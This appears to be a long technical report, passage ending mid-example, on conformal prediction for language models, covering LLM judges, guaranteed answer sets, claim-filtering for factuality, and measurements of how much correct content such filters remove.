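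Human labelling is expensive, so many studies use a language model as the judge. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), GPT-4o's labels for short factual answers matched individual human annotators' labels 83% to 93% of the time. The model judges in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* matched the human majority 86% of the time. *CAAFC* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.95 between people and models, but it compared the human majority with labels on which the models were unanimous.

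Monperrus gave five models a list of the false statements he had already found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. GPT-4o mini found 34% of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 found 92%, but 28% of the errors it reported were false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro found 88%, with almost no false alarms. Models used as judges ordinarily have no such list, which makes the task harder.

A judge's small error rate per claim adds up over a long answer, in the same way as the model's own mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, it will accept every claim in an answer with thirty true claims only 21% of the time.

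A lenient judge is worse for the user than a strict one. Suppose a system meets its target and 90% of its answers pass the judge, but 5% of those contain an error the judge missed. Then 85.5% of all answers (0.90 × 0.95) both pass and are correct. Some of the rejected 10% may also be correct, but the user has no assurance of that.

The usual experiments do not reveal this gap. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, a language model labels the claims for both calibration and evaluation. If it misses the same kinds of error both times, the measured error rate can match the target while the true rate is higher.

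### Correcting for wrong labels

Statisticians can repair a conformal guarantee if they know how the labels go wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a correction for uniform noise, in which a known share ε of the labels is replaced by labels drawn at random from the full list. The share of noisy labels that fall inside the conformal sets is then a mixture: (1 − ε) times the true coverage, plus ε times the share of the list that an average set contains. Solving for the true coverage gives

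true coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × average share of the list) / (1 − ε).

Suppose that 10% of the labels on the five-grade eye scans are random and the average set contains 1.5 grades, or 30% of the list. If the sets contain 84% of the noisy labels, true coverage is (0.84 − 0.03) / 0.9 = 90%. A hospital that required 90% coverage of the noisy labels would get larger sets than it needs. The corrected guarantee also subtracts a small allowance for estimating these quantities from a limited sample.

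Random label errors often make an uncorrected method too cautious. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) explains that when noise only spreads the labels out, ordinary conformal prediction keeps its coverage but returns very wide intervals. *SCOPE* (2026) reports an experiment on models that judge which of two responses is better and abstain when unsure. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random, the error rate among accepted judgements stayed below the 10% target, but at the highest noise level the share of comparisons the models judged fell almost to zero in many cases.

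A language model's mistakes as a judge are probably not random. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. A judge that tends to accept plausible falsehoods makes the system look better than it is, so calibration sets the threshold too low. Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines their verdicts into one probability, then uses separate labelled examples to return "yes", "no" or, when the case is unclear, both. This method still requires trustworthy labels for those examples.

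A more direct remedy is to have experts recheck a sample of the answers that passed. If they find missed errors in 5% of them, about 95% of all answers have to pass for 90% to both pass and be correct. Rechecking 100 answers would cost about $8,500 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, with their average of 11 claims per answer. The 5% is an estimate from a sample, and it may change once the system adopts a stricter threshold, because different answers will then pass.

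## Can a system return several answers and guarantee that one is acceptable?

The conformal recipe tests all five grades on an eye scan and keeps the ones that fit. A system can't test every possible text, but it can ask a language model the same question repeatedly and collect the answers, which usually vary. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) was the first full attempt to build a guarantee this way. Its system returns a set of answers and guarantees that, for most questions, the set contains at least one that the judge used in calibration would accept.

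### Sampling, rejecting and stopping

For each question, the system goes through three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard the answer if its quality score is too low, or if its wording is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Compute a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if the score is high enough or the sampling budget has run out (20 answers in the experiments). Otherwise, return to step 1.

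The quality score is the probability the model assigned to the answer, adjusted for length. For the confidence score, Quach and colleagues tried the number of samples drawn, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

If every sample independently had the same known chance of being acceptable, the system could calculate how many to draw before stopping. With a chance of 30%, the probability that seven samples all fail is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so seven are enough for a 90% guarantee. In reality the chance is unknown and varies between questions, so the system needs labelled examples to set its three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence.

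### Learn Then Test

Quach and colleagues set their three thresholds with Learn Then Test, a 2021 method that treats each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test. The conformal recipe of sorting the calibration scores and picking the right one works for a single threshold, but not for three that affect each other.

The test starts from the assumption that a combination is bad, meaning its sets contain no acceptable answer for more than a share α of questions. Suppose α is 0.1 and the combination fails on 4 of 100 calibration questions. If its true failure rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur only 2.4% of the time. A user who accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad combination can therefore reject the assumption and use this one.

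Ten values for each of three thresholds make 1,000 combinations. If every combination truly failed 10% of the time, about 24 would still be expected to show four or fewer failures in 100 questions by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv split the permitted risk among the thresholds they tried, but with 1,000 combinations, a combination would pass only if it had no failures in the 100 questions.

Quach and colleagues use a less wasteful correction. They set aside some of the data to find promising combinations and rank them from most to least likely to pass. They then test the combinations in that order on fresh data, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad combination only if it accepts the first bad one on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. Among the combinations that pass, they choose the one that best balances small sets and few unnecessary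 samples.

The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new questions and the outer one is over calibration sets. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the calibration data lead to thresholds that fail on more than 10% of future questions. This is stricter than the marginal guarantee for the eye scans, which averages over calibration sets. It still averages over questions, and it requires independent questions from one source. Quach and colleagues note that the independence requirement excludes conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous ones.

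### Trivia, news summaries and X-ray reports

Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, summaries of news articles and reports on chest X-rays. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it. For trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large, on average, as those from counting samples. For the two tasks with longer texts, counting samples gave sets of about the same size but drew more samples than necessary.

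CheXbert, a program that labels a report for 14 conditions, judged the X-ray reports. A report was acceptable if all 14 labels matched those of a radiologist's report. In one example, the system stopped after three reports, of which only the third was acceptable. That report mentioned scarring only in the right lung, although the radiologist had also seen some in the left. CheXbert missed the error because its labels do not distinguish left from right. The example used α = 0.7, so the system guaranteed an acceptable report for only 30% of X-rays.

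Quach and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds when the judge is too strict, because every answer such a judge accepts is acceptable. It may not hold when the judge is too lenient, as CheXbert was here.

### When the model never finds an acceptable answer

For some questions, a model may produce no acceptable answer within its budget, whatever the thresholds. The only set guaranteed to contain an acceptable answer is then the set of all possible texts. Returning that set gives the reader no information, so it amounts to abstaining.

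Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, measured this limit on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini found a correct answer within 25 attempts for about 85% of them, so no method could reach an error level α below 0.15 without abstaining on some. Conformal language modeling abstained on every problem until α reached 0.2, and still abstained sometimes until α reached 0.25. One reason is that its rejection rules sometimes discard correct answers. Another is that it answers no problems at all unless it finds valid thresholds, in which case it answers all of them. Newer models solve nearly all of these problems, but the limit applies to any model on questions too hard for it.

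Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, avoided the problem by assuming in their proof that at least one sampled answer is correct. Their method needs only the text of the answers, and ranks an answer higher if its meaning recurs among the samples. If that assumption held for 85% of questions, 90% coverage among those would be 76.5% coverage overall.

Shahrokhi and colleagues' own method, generative prediction sets, fixes the number of answers to sample before drawing any. A small predictor estimates p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, from the question alone. The required number of attempts is ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up. At α = 0.1, an estimate of 30% gives seven attempts and an estimate of 5% gives 45.

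The estimates can be too low, so the method adds a margin. For each calibration question, it records how many more attempts the model needed than the formula predicted, then sets the margin by applying the usual conformal procedure to these differences. If the margin is three, the first question gets ten attempts. The second would need 48, which exceeds the budget of 25, so the system abstains on that question only.

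Shahrokhi and colleagues discuss four benchmarks in detail. On three of them, with α near 0.1, at least 45% of all questions received a set containing an acceptable answer. The method did less well on the fourth, a programming benchmark, where the predictor had only 150 training examples.

Abstentions count as successes in this guarantee, so the failure rate among the questions the system answers can be higher than α, just as it could among eye scans whose set contains a single grade.

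### Estimating what the samples missed

A system can also judge from its samples whether it has probably missed the correct answer. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues add an item called "Everything Else" to a set when the correct answer may be one the model has not yet produced. They aim to add it as rarely as possible, because a set that includes it rules out no answers.

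One approach uses the Good–Turing estimator, an old statistical tool for estimating the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared. For example, a model might answer an arithmetic problem ten times, giving "42" six times, "40" twice, and "36" and "48" once each. Two of the ten samples are answers that occurred only once, so the estimated chance that another sample would give a new answer is 2/10, or 20%. This is because, if each sample is compared with the other nine, only "36" and "48" would have been new.

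The system can estimate how much another sample would help from N₂, the number of answers that occurred exactly twice. After t samples, one more should lower the unseen probability by about 2N₂/t². Here only "40" occurred twice, so the estimated gain is 2 × 1/100, or two percentage points. The system keeps sampling while the estimated gain is above a threshold, set to keep the average number of samples within a budget. The estimated gain is zero after either ten identical answers or ten different ones, so in both cases the system moves on to a question where more samples may help.

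Calibration then determines what goes into each set. The scores always rank answers the model has produced ahead of "Everything Else", which is added first to the sets for questions with the largest estimated unseen probability.

Noorani and colleagues compared the method with conformal language modeling and its later variant SCOPE-Gen, after adding "Everything Else" to both. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 16% of their method's sets needed the extra item at 95% coverage, compared with 70% for conformal language modeling and 61% for SCOPE-Gen, with the same average number of samples. On questions about dates, at 70% coverage, the figures were 25% for their method and 32% for conformal language modeling. These tests used only 250 to 300 questions each, and the results varied considerably between random splits.

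The estimate describes what the model is likely to write, which may not be true. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated probability of an unseen answer is zero. Calibration on labelled questions corrects for such cases only on average.

Long answers cause a further problem. The counts require grouping answers with the same meaning, which Noorani and colleagues do with another language model. Two long reports rarely mean exactly the same thing, so nearly every sample would form its own group. The estimated total probability of unseen answers would then be close to 100%, and most sets would need to include "Everything Else".

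### Fewer thresholds, or a different one for each question

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went back to a single threshold. For trivia questions, the system samples answers until the best one's score passes the threshold, then removes duplicates. Calibration finds the lowest threshold at which enough calibration sets contain a correct answer. With the same model and questions that Quach and colleagues had used, the sets were smaller than theirs at most coverage levels. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute this to having one threshold instead of several, but part of the difference may come from the guarantee, which is marginal and therefore easier to meet.

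Conf-Gen also relaxes an assumption of conformal risk control, the method it extends. That method requires that a more cautious threshold never makes the result worse for any question. This holds when a more cautious threshold only adds answers to a set. It can fail when a system tries increasingly capable models in turn and returns the first answer with a good enough score. A higher threshold passes more questions to the stronger models, which occasionally get wrong what a weaker one got right. Conf-Gen requires only that caution helps on average, so it can cover a system that returns a single answer. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is harder to verify.

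The framework also allows people to judge outputs without a reference answer and gives the system an explicit option to abstain, which again counts as a success. In one test, it controlled how often a chatbot asked enough clarifying questions before answering. That guarantee covered whether the user's final question was unambiguous, not whether the answer was right.

Using the same threshold for every question can produce sets that fail too often on hard questions and are needlessly large for easy ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) makes the threshold depend on features of the question, such as the average score that a separate checking model gives to the sampled answers. The paper tests this on GSM8K with five samples per problem and a 95% coverage target, dividing the problems into five groups by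 estimated difficulty.

| Method on GSM8K | Coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all problems | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Varying threshold, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Varying threshold, full sets with a safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |

The varying threshold clearly raises coverage for the worst group, but that coverage is still well below 95%. The guarantee holds for averages weighted by the chosen features, not for each of the five groups separately.

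The sets seem to be smaller mostly because of a shortcut that drops every answer sampled after the best-scoring one in the set. The coverage theorem does not apply to these shortened sets. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, their coverage was 76.2% against a target of 80%, while the full sets with a safety margin reached 80.1%. On GSM8K, the top-ranked answer alone was acceptable more often than the overall target required, so with a good checking model there was little reason to return a set.

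### When a set is useful

A set leaves the final choice to the reader, so it is most useful when recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one. Someone who receives three possible dates for a battle can look them up. A programmer can run tests on several candidate programs, though a system with access to the same tests could run them itself and return a program that passes. The coverage guarantee would then describe how often the system finds such a program. Sets are less suitable when the answers are actions with consequences. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also applied Conf-Gen to software agents that do tasks on the web, such as reserving a hotel, but a traveller would not want an agent to make several reservations to get one right.

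Five long reports are much harder to use, even if one of them is sound. If each contains thirty claims, the reader may have to check 150, and anyone able to do that could have corrected the first report instead. In the X-ray example, one report mentions a compressed vertebra, another suggests past asbestos exposure, and the third mentions scarring in the right lung. A patient cannot choose between them, and a radiologist who studies the X-ray closely enough to choose has done most of the work of writing a report.

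The reports are more useful for what they have in common. If every statement in at least one report is true, any statement that all of them make must be true. A 90% guarantee for the set therefore also applies to the shared statements, provided the judge accepts only reports without errors. All three X-ray reports describe the outline of the heart as normal, and so did the radiologist. The system could give the reader only the shared statements as a single text, but this may be very short if the reports differ widely.

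## Can an answer be cut down until what remains is probably all true?

The statements that several sampled answers share form a text that is less detailed than any of the answers but more likely to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, starts from one answer and deletes doubtful claims until everything left is true with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

### A vague answer as a large set

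Conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the truth, so applying it to a single text requires finding a set that the text represents. For example, if a classifier labels one of the eye scans "diseased", that label represents a set of four of the five grades, and it is correct if the true grade is in that set.

Mohri and Hashimoto extend this to language through entailment. A text stands for the set of all statements that entail it. They illustrate the idea with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born, for which the reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Four possible answers give four sets:

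| Answer | The set it stands for | Is the reference in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| "In Louisville, Kentucky" | Statements that place the birth in Louisville | No |
| "In Kentucky" | Statements that place it anywhere in Kentucky | Yes |
| "In the United States" | Statements that place it anywhere in the country | Yes |
| No answer | All statements | Yes |

The set for an answer y is E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}. The reference y* belongs to E(y) exactly when y* entails y, which is also the definition of a correct answer. Guaranteeing that the set contains y* is therefore the same as guaranteeing that the answer is correct. Nobody has to list the set, so the unlimited number of possible texts isn't a problem.

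A system can make its text safer by making it vaguer, just as it makes its output for the eye scans safer by adding grades to the set. Deleting a claim is a simple way to make text vaguer. More statements entail "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" than entail "Lincoln was born in Kentucky and became a lawyer". If the system deletes every claim, it has abstained, and the empty answer counts as correct.

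### The algorithm

The theorem covers any way of making an answer gradually vaguer, provided the last stage makes no claims at all. Mohri and Hashimoto's own version works on claims. Calibration has five steps:

1. Take n questions, have the model answer each one, and split every answer into claims.
2. Give each claim a score that should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. Have a judge decide whether the reference entails each claim.
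4. Find each answer's safe threshold, the lowest threshold from which all surviving claims are true, however much further it rises. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if no claim is false.
5. Sort the n safe thresholds and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off.

For a new question, the system splits the model's answer into claims and scores them in the same way. It keeps only the claims that score above the cut-off and merges them into a new text. This stage needs no judge or reference. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that receive reference documents with each question, uses this same rule. The original method also keeps claims exactly at the cut-off, but it adds a little random noise to the scores so that ties do not matter.

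The judge can save work in step 3 by starting with an answer's highest-scoring claim, working down and stopping at the first false one. The claims below it cannot affect the safe threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set contains 19 biographies and α is 0.1. One biography has four claims, with scores of 0.90, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.35, and only the third is false. Its safe threshold is 0.58. The true claim at 0.35 doesn't affect this threshold, because any threshold low enough to keep that claim would also keep the false one.

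Five of the 19 biographies contain no false claims, so their safe threshold is zero. In order, the 19 thresholds are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.58, 0.64, 0.69, 0.74, 0.91

The formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest threshold is 0.74. With this cut-off, 18 of the calibration biographies would keep only true claims. The remaining one would still contain the false claim that scored 0.91.

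The new answer is the five-claim biography of Martin Monperrus from earlier, with invented scores:

| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 | 0.93 | Yes | Kept |
| His thesis was on model-driven software engineering | 0.88 | Yes | Kept |
| Jean-Marc Jézéquel supervised it | 0.81 | Yes | Kept |
| He did postdoctoral research at TU Darmstadt | 0.66 | Yes | Deleted |
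| He took his doctorate in 2007 | 0.52 | No | Deleted |

The user receives: "Martin Monperrus took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1. Jean-Marc Jézéquel supervised his thesis on model-driven software engineering." This answer omits the wrong year, but also a true claim about Darmstadt. At α = 0.2, the cut-off would be the 16th smallest threshold, 0.64, and the Darmstadt claim would be kept, but the permitted error rate would be twice as high.

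If the wrong year had scored 0.80, it would have stayed in the answer at α = 0.1. The guarantee allows false claims to remain in up to 10% of answers, and the user cannot tell which ones.

### The theorem

If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, along with their references, and α is at least 1/(n+1), then

1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The proof applies the rank argument from the eye scans to safe thresholds. The new biography also has a safe threshold, which is unknown because no judge has labelled its claims. With probability 18/20, this threshold is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration threshold, in which case a cut-off of 0.74 removes every false claim.

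As with the scans, the 90% share of correct answers is an average over questions and calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much this share varies between calibration sets. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the long-run share follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in twelve would give a cut-off that leaves fewer than 80% of answers correct.

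The upper bound limits how overcautious the method can be. It requires an extra condition called nestedness, which means that raising the threshold never turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. Deleting claims satisfies this condition. Rewriting the whole answer in vaguer words at each stage may not, because the vaguer version could contain a new mistake. The lower bound still holds for a system that rewrites, since a threshold counts as safe only if the answer is correct at that threshold and at every higher one. But the text produced at the cut-off may be correct even when the cut-off is below the answer's safe threshold, so the share of correct answers can exceed the upper bound.

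The upper bound also assumes that no two answers have the same safe threshold, but answers without false claims can. If 98% of a model's answers are already fully correct, a system with a 90% target deletes almost nothing, and the share of fully correct answers stays near 98%.

### The judge, the merger and the scores

The proof uses only ranks, so it does not depend on how good the components are. The judge determines what "correct" means, so the earlier points about lenient judges apply here too. Mistakes in splitting the answer into claims matter less than they do when claims are used only to grade a text, because the system rebuilds the answer from the extracted claims. Any content the splitter misses is left out rather than reaching the reader unchecked.

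Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the reference entails the merged text exactly when it entails every claim in that text, so the merging step must neither add nor drop a claim. They used GPT-4 to merge the claims and instructed it to use only the facts provided. Their published examples contain small departures. One text describes a basketball player as someone "who is a person". Another introduces an athlete's bronze medal with "Most notably", a judgement that was not in the original answer.

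A cautious user can avoid this assumption by having the judge assess the merged texts directly. The judge checks the text made from the top claim alone, then the text made from the top two, and so on until a text fails. The guarantee then covers the wording the reader sees, but labelling takes more work.

The guarantee would be valid even with random scores, because the scoring function affects only how much of the answer is kept. Suppose every answer has exactly one false claim. To remove it from 90% of answers using random scores, the system would have to delete about 90% of all claims. With perfect scores, it would delete only the false ones.

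Mohri and Hashimoto compared three practical scoring methods against random scores. The simplest gives higher scores to claims that appear earlier in the answer. Another uses GPT-4's stated confidence in each claim, from 1 for obvious facts to 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people.

Frequency scoring worked best. It relies on repetition: when a model answers the same question again, well-learned facts tend to recur, while invented details vary. The system samples five more answers, and GPT-4 records whether each one supports, contradicts or is unrelated to each claim. Claims that appear in more of the answers score higher, and GPT-4's confidence breaks ties. The idea comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which used agreement between samples to find false statements in articles written by GPT-3. That method doesn't need an outside database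 or access to the model's internal probabilities.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, frequency scoring cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. When many calibration answers contain such mistakes, the cut-off rises to the top of the scale and little of each answer remains.

More elaborate scorers have not clearly improved on the basic idea. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared several ways of measuring agreement between samples. Measuring how strongly the other answers entail each claim worked as well as or better than two more complex methods. One of these converts each claim into a question and asks the model that question repeatedly. The other builds a network of claims and the answers that entail them, and gives high scores to claims in a central position.

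### Allowing a few false claims

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a less strict variant, which guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that at least a fraction a of the surviving claims are true. Only the safe threshold changes. It becomes the lowest threshold such that, at that threshold and every higher one, at least a fraction a of the surviving claims are true.

This variant has no upper bound, because deleting a true claim can lower the fraction. Suppose an answer has five claims, a is 75%, and only the claim with the second-highest score is false. Keeping all five gives 80% true claims, which passes, but keeping the top three gives 67% and keeping the top two gives 50%, which both fail. The safe threshold must therefore be high enough to leave only the top claim, even though the full answer passes.

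The guarantee applies to the list of claims, not to the merged text, because there is no agreed way to count the claims in prose. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest giving the reader the list along with the text. They tested the variant with the required share of correct claims set at 70% for biographies, 90% for general questions and 80% for mathematics. The system deleted fewer claims than under the strict standard, but they describe the gains as small.

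*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the average share of surviving claims that are false, so an answer may contain many false claims if enough other answers contain none. Raising the threshold can raise this share as well as lower it, so the procedure starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it only while the average on the calibration answers, plus an allowance for the new answer, stays within the target. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, the share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives. The proof permits a small excess over the target, which depends on how far replacing one calibration answer could move the threshold.

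### Tests on GPT-4

In experiments run around the start of 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims, score the claims and merge the ones that were kept. They took the first 50 prompts from each of three collections: FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions (real Google search queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). For MATH, they treated each step of a solution as a claim.

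After finding many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies, they used Google searches to help them label each claim themselves as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as errors, so one filtered answer could keep the opinion that Real Madrid and Barcelona are among Spain's most famous football teams.

To test the theorem, they split each set of 50 answers at random into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average share of correct answers was very close to the target. They measured this on the labelled claims, so the test did not include errors introduced by merging. Across splits, the share had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. By the formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, a calibration set of 25 accounts for about five points at α = 0.1 and eight at α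 = 0.2. The rest comes from testing on only 25 answers.

To see how much text the guarantee costs, Mohri and Hashimoto filtered each answer using a cut-off computed from the other 49. With frequency scoring, the approximate results were:

| Prompts | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
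| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

On MATH, the share of correct answers could reach 95% with most of the steps kept. These improvements are large, but each is based on 50 answers, so a single answer changes the result by two percentage points. How much has to be removed depends heavily on the questions, the model and the scorer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used a different scorer and smaller models that looked up documents, and only 4% to 31% of claims remained at a 95% target.

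At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method did more than keep easy answers and reject hard ones. The amount removed varied. GPT-4's answer about John Estes listed four people with that name, and the filtered version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A paragraph on the architect Zelma Wilson was reduced to the statement that she was an American architect. For a Colombian high jumper, the system removed every claim and recommended a search engine instead, a reply that counts towards the 80%.

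Replacing each claim's score with its rank within the answer makes the losses more even, because the system then deletes a similar share of every answer. However, the average loss is slightly higher, and the system also deletes claims from answers that had no errors.

Labels collected for one system can't be relied on to calibrate another. Changing the model, splitter or scorer changes the distribution of safe thresholds, and the calibration answers are no longer exchangeable with new ones. When Chen and colleagues reused the original GPT-4 labels to filter answers from smaller models, the share of correct answers sometimes fell below the target.

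Deleting steps from a mathematical argument can work well. In one problem, GPT-4 was given two equations and had to find how many "treeks" weigh as much as one "squig". It made an algebra mistake halfway through and got 10/3 instead of 3. The filtered answer stops just before the mistake, with a correct equation that the reader can finish solving.

But the method judges each step separately. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the rule to say that the truth must imply each surviving claim, but the claims need not follow from one another. Another MATH problem asks for the sum of all integers that satisfy two inequalities. The right answer is −15, from −7 and −8, but GPT-4 found −7 and 7 and gave a sum of 0. The filter removed the false claim that −7 and 7 satisfy both inequalities but kept the next step, so the filtered solution ends with "The sum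 of the integers −7 and 7 is 0." That sentence is true, but a reader would take 0 as the answer.

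## What is lost when doubtful claims are removed?

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct, so a system could meet a 90% target by returning nothing for a random 90% of questions and nonsense for the rest. Such a system would be useless, but filters with strict targets can come close to it.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) measured this loss for models that look up documents before they answer. On the Google queries in Natural Questions, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers contained only supported claims. With a 95% target, the filter left 83% of the answers empty. If empty answers count as correct, the total is about 98%, which meets the target, but only 89% of the answers that still contained text were fully supported.

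In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, only 10% to 51% of answers kept at least one claim at the same target, depending on the model and dataset. This is partly because each calibration set had only 30 answers. With that many answers and α = 0.05, the recipe uses the highest of the 30 safe thresholds. A single false claim with a very high score in the calibration set therefore determines how much the filter deletes from every new answer.

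### Measuring what is left

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues studied the problem by comparing 13 open models from four families, with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. They gave each model a reference text along with the question and assumed that the text was sufficient to answer it, so a failed search could not affect the results. The reference was the person's Wikipedia page for 601 biographies, a passage containing the answer for about 1,000 Natural Questions queries, and background notes written by GPT-5 nano for about 1,000 MATH problems.

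GPT-5 nano also split the answers into claims and labelled them. On a sample of 200 claims, its labels agreed with those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. Its labels were about as reliable as one person's, but "correct" is a fairly loose standard when people disagree on about a quarter of the claims.

The study used four measures in addition to the usual share of correct answers. To see how they differ, suppose a system answers 100 questions, and 80 of its unfiltered answers contain enough correct information to answer the question. The filter removes every claim from 60 answers. Of the other 40, 36 have no false claims and 24 still contain enough to answer the question.

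| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, counting empty ones | 96% |
| Non-empty answers | 40% |
| Correct answers among the non-empty ones | 90% |
| Answers that are sufficient after filtering | 24% |
| Sufficient answers that stay sufficient | 30% |

The last measure separates the filter's effect from the model's. Twenty of the answers were inadequate before filtering, and a filter that only deletes claims could not have improved them.

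At high targets, every scoring method kept few of the true claims. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one at keeping answers sufficient. Asking the model for a number instead of yes or no helped, as did averaging several scores, but asking it to reason step by step made no consistent difference.

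Much smaller entailment models, which only judge whether one text supports another, matched or beat the language models on biographies. On mathematics, filtering with the language models' scores kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.

Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model DeBERTa needs over 100 times less computation than the language model gpt-oss-20b. The difference in their own table is smaller, though still large. For 2,000 tokens (pieces of text), gpt-oss-20b needs 1.44 × 10¹³ operations and DeBERTa needs 4.9 × 10¹¹, a ratio of about 29. The ratio to DeBERTa is 67 for Qwen3-8B and 306 for DeepSeek-R1, but the ratio of gpt-oss-20b to RoBERTa, the other entailment model, is only 9. Averaging five scores per claim, as the study does in other experiments, would raise the ratio of 29 to about 147, which may explain the reported figure.

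### Mismatched data and planted errors

When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 labels instead of the tested model's own answers, the share of correct answers fell, especially on mathematics. Some entailment scorers seemed to handle this change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims. They did worse when Llama 3.2 3B wrote the answers.

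In a harsher test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each new answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote each false claim by altering a true one, and tried again if it judged that it would not plausibly make that mistake itself. The share of correct answers fell sharply as the replacement rate rose, and on mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because planting errors only in the new answers deliberately breaks exchangeability. The test is also severe. In a biography with thirty true claims, the 10% rate adds three false ones, and the answer counts as correct only if the filter removes all three. Still, the filter uses only the scores, which often failed to separate plausible falsehoods from true claims.

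Planting errors in the calibration answers too can restore the guarantee. When 25% of the true claims in new answers were replaced with false ones, calibrating with a 10% error rate left the share of correct answers below the target. Calibrating with 25% met the target, and 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. But many more answers were left empty, especially in mathematics, because convincing falsehoods in the calibration answers raise the filter's cut-off. An operator would also have to know roughly how many such errors to expect in new answers.

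### Steps that rely on other steps

The original filter can keep a step after deleting the claims that support it, as it did with the sum of −7 and 7. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* therefore sets a stricter standard. An answer is coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

To apply this standard, GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The filter removes every claim that scores below a threshold, then every claim that relies on a removed one, directly or through other claims. Calibration works as before, except that a threshold is safe only if the filtered text is coherently factual at that threshold and every higher one.

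Suppose two adults and three children buy tickets at £8 per adult and £5 per child, and pay with a £50 note. A model calculates their change in four steps, which have scores invented for this example. The last step is wrong because the correct change is £19.

| Step | Relies on | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The adults' tickets cost £16 | The question | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2. The children's tickets cost £15 | The question | 0.58 | 0.64 |
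| 3. The total is £31 | Steps 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4. The change is £21 | Step 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

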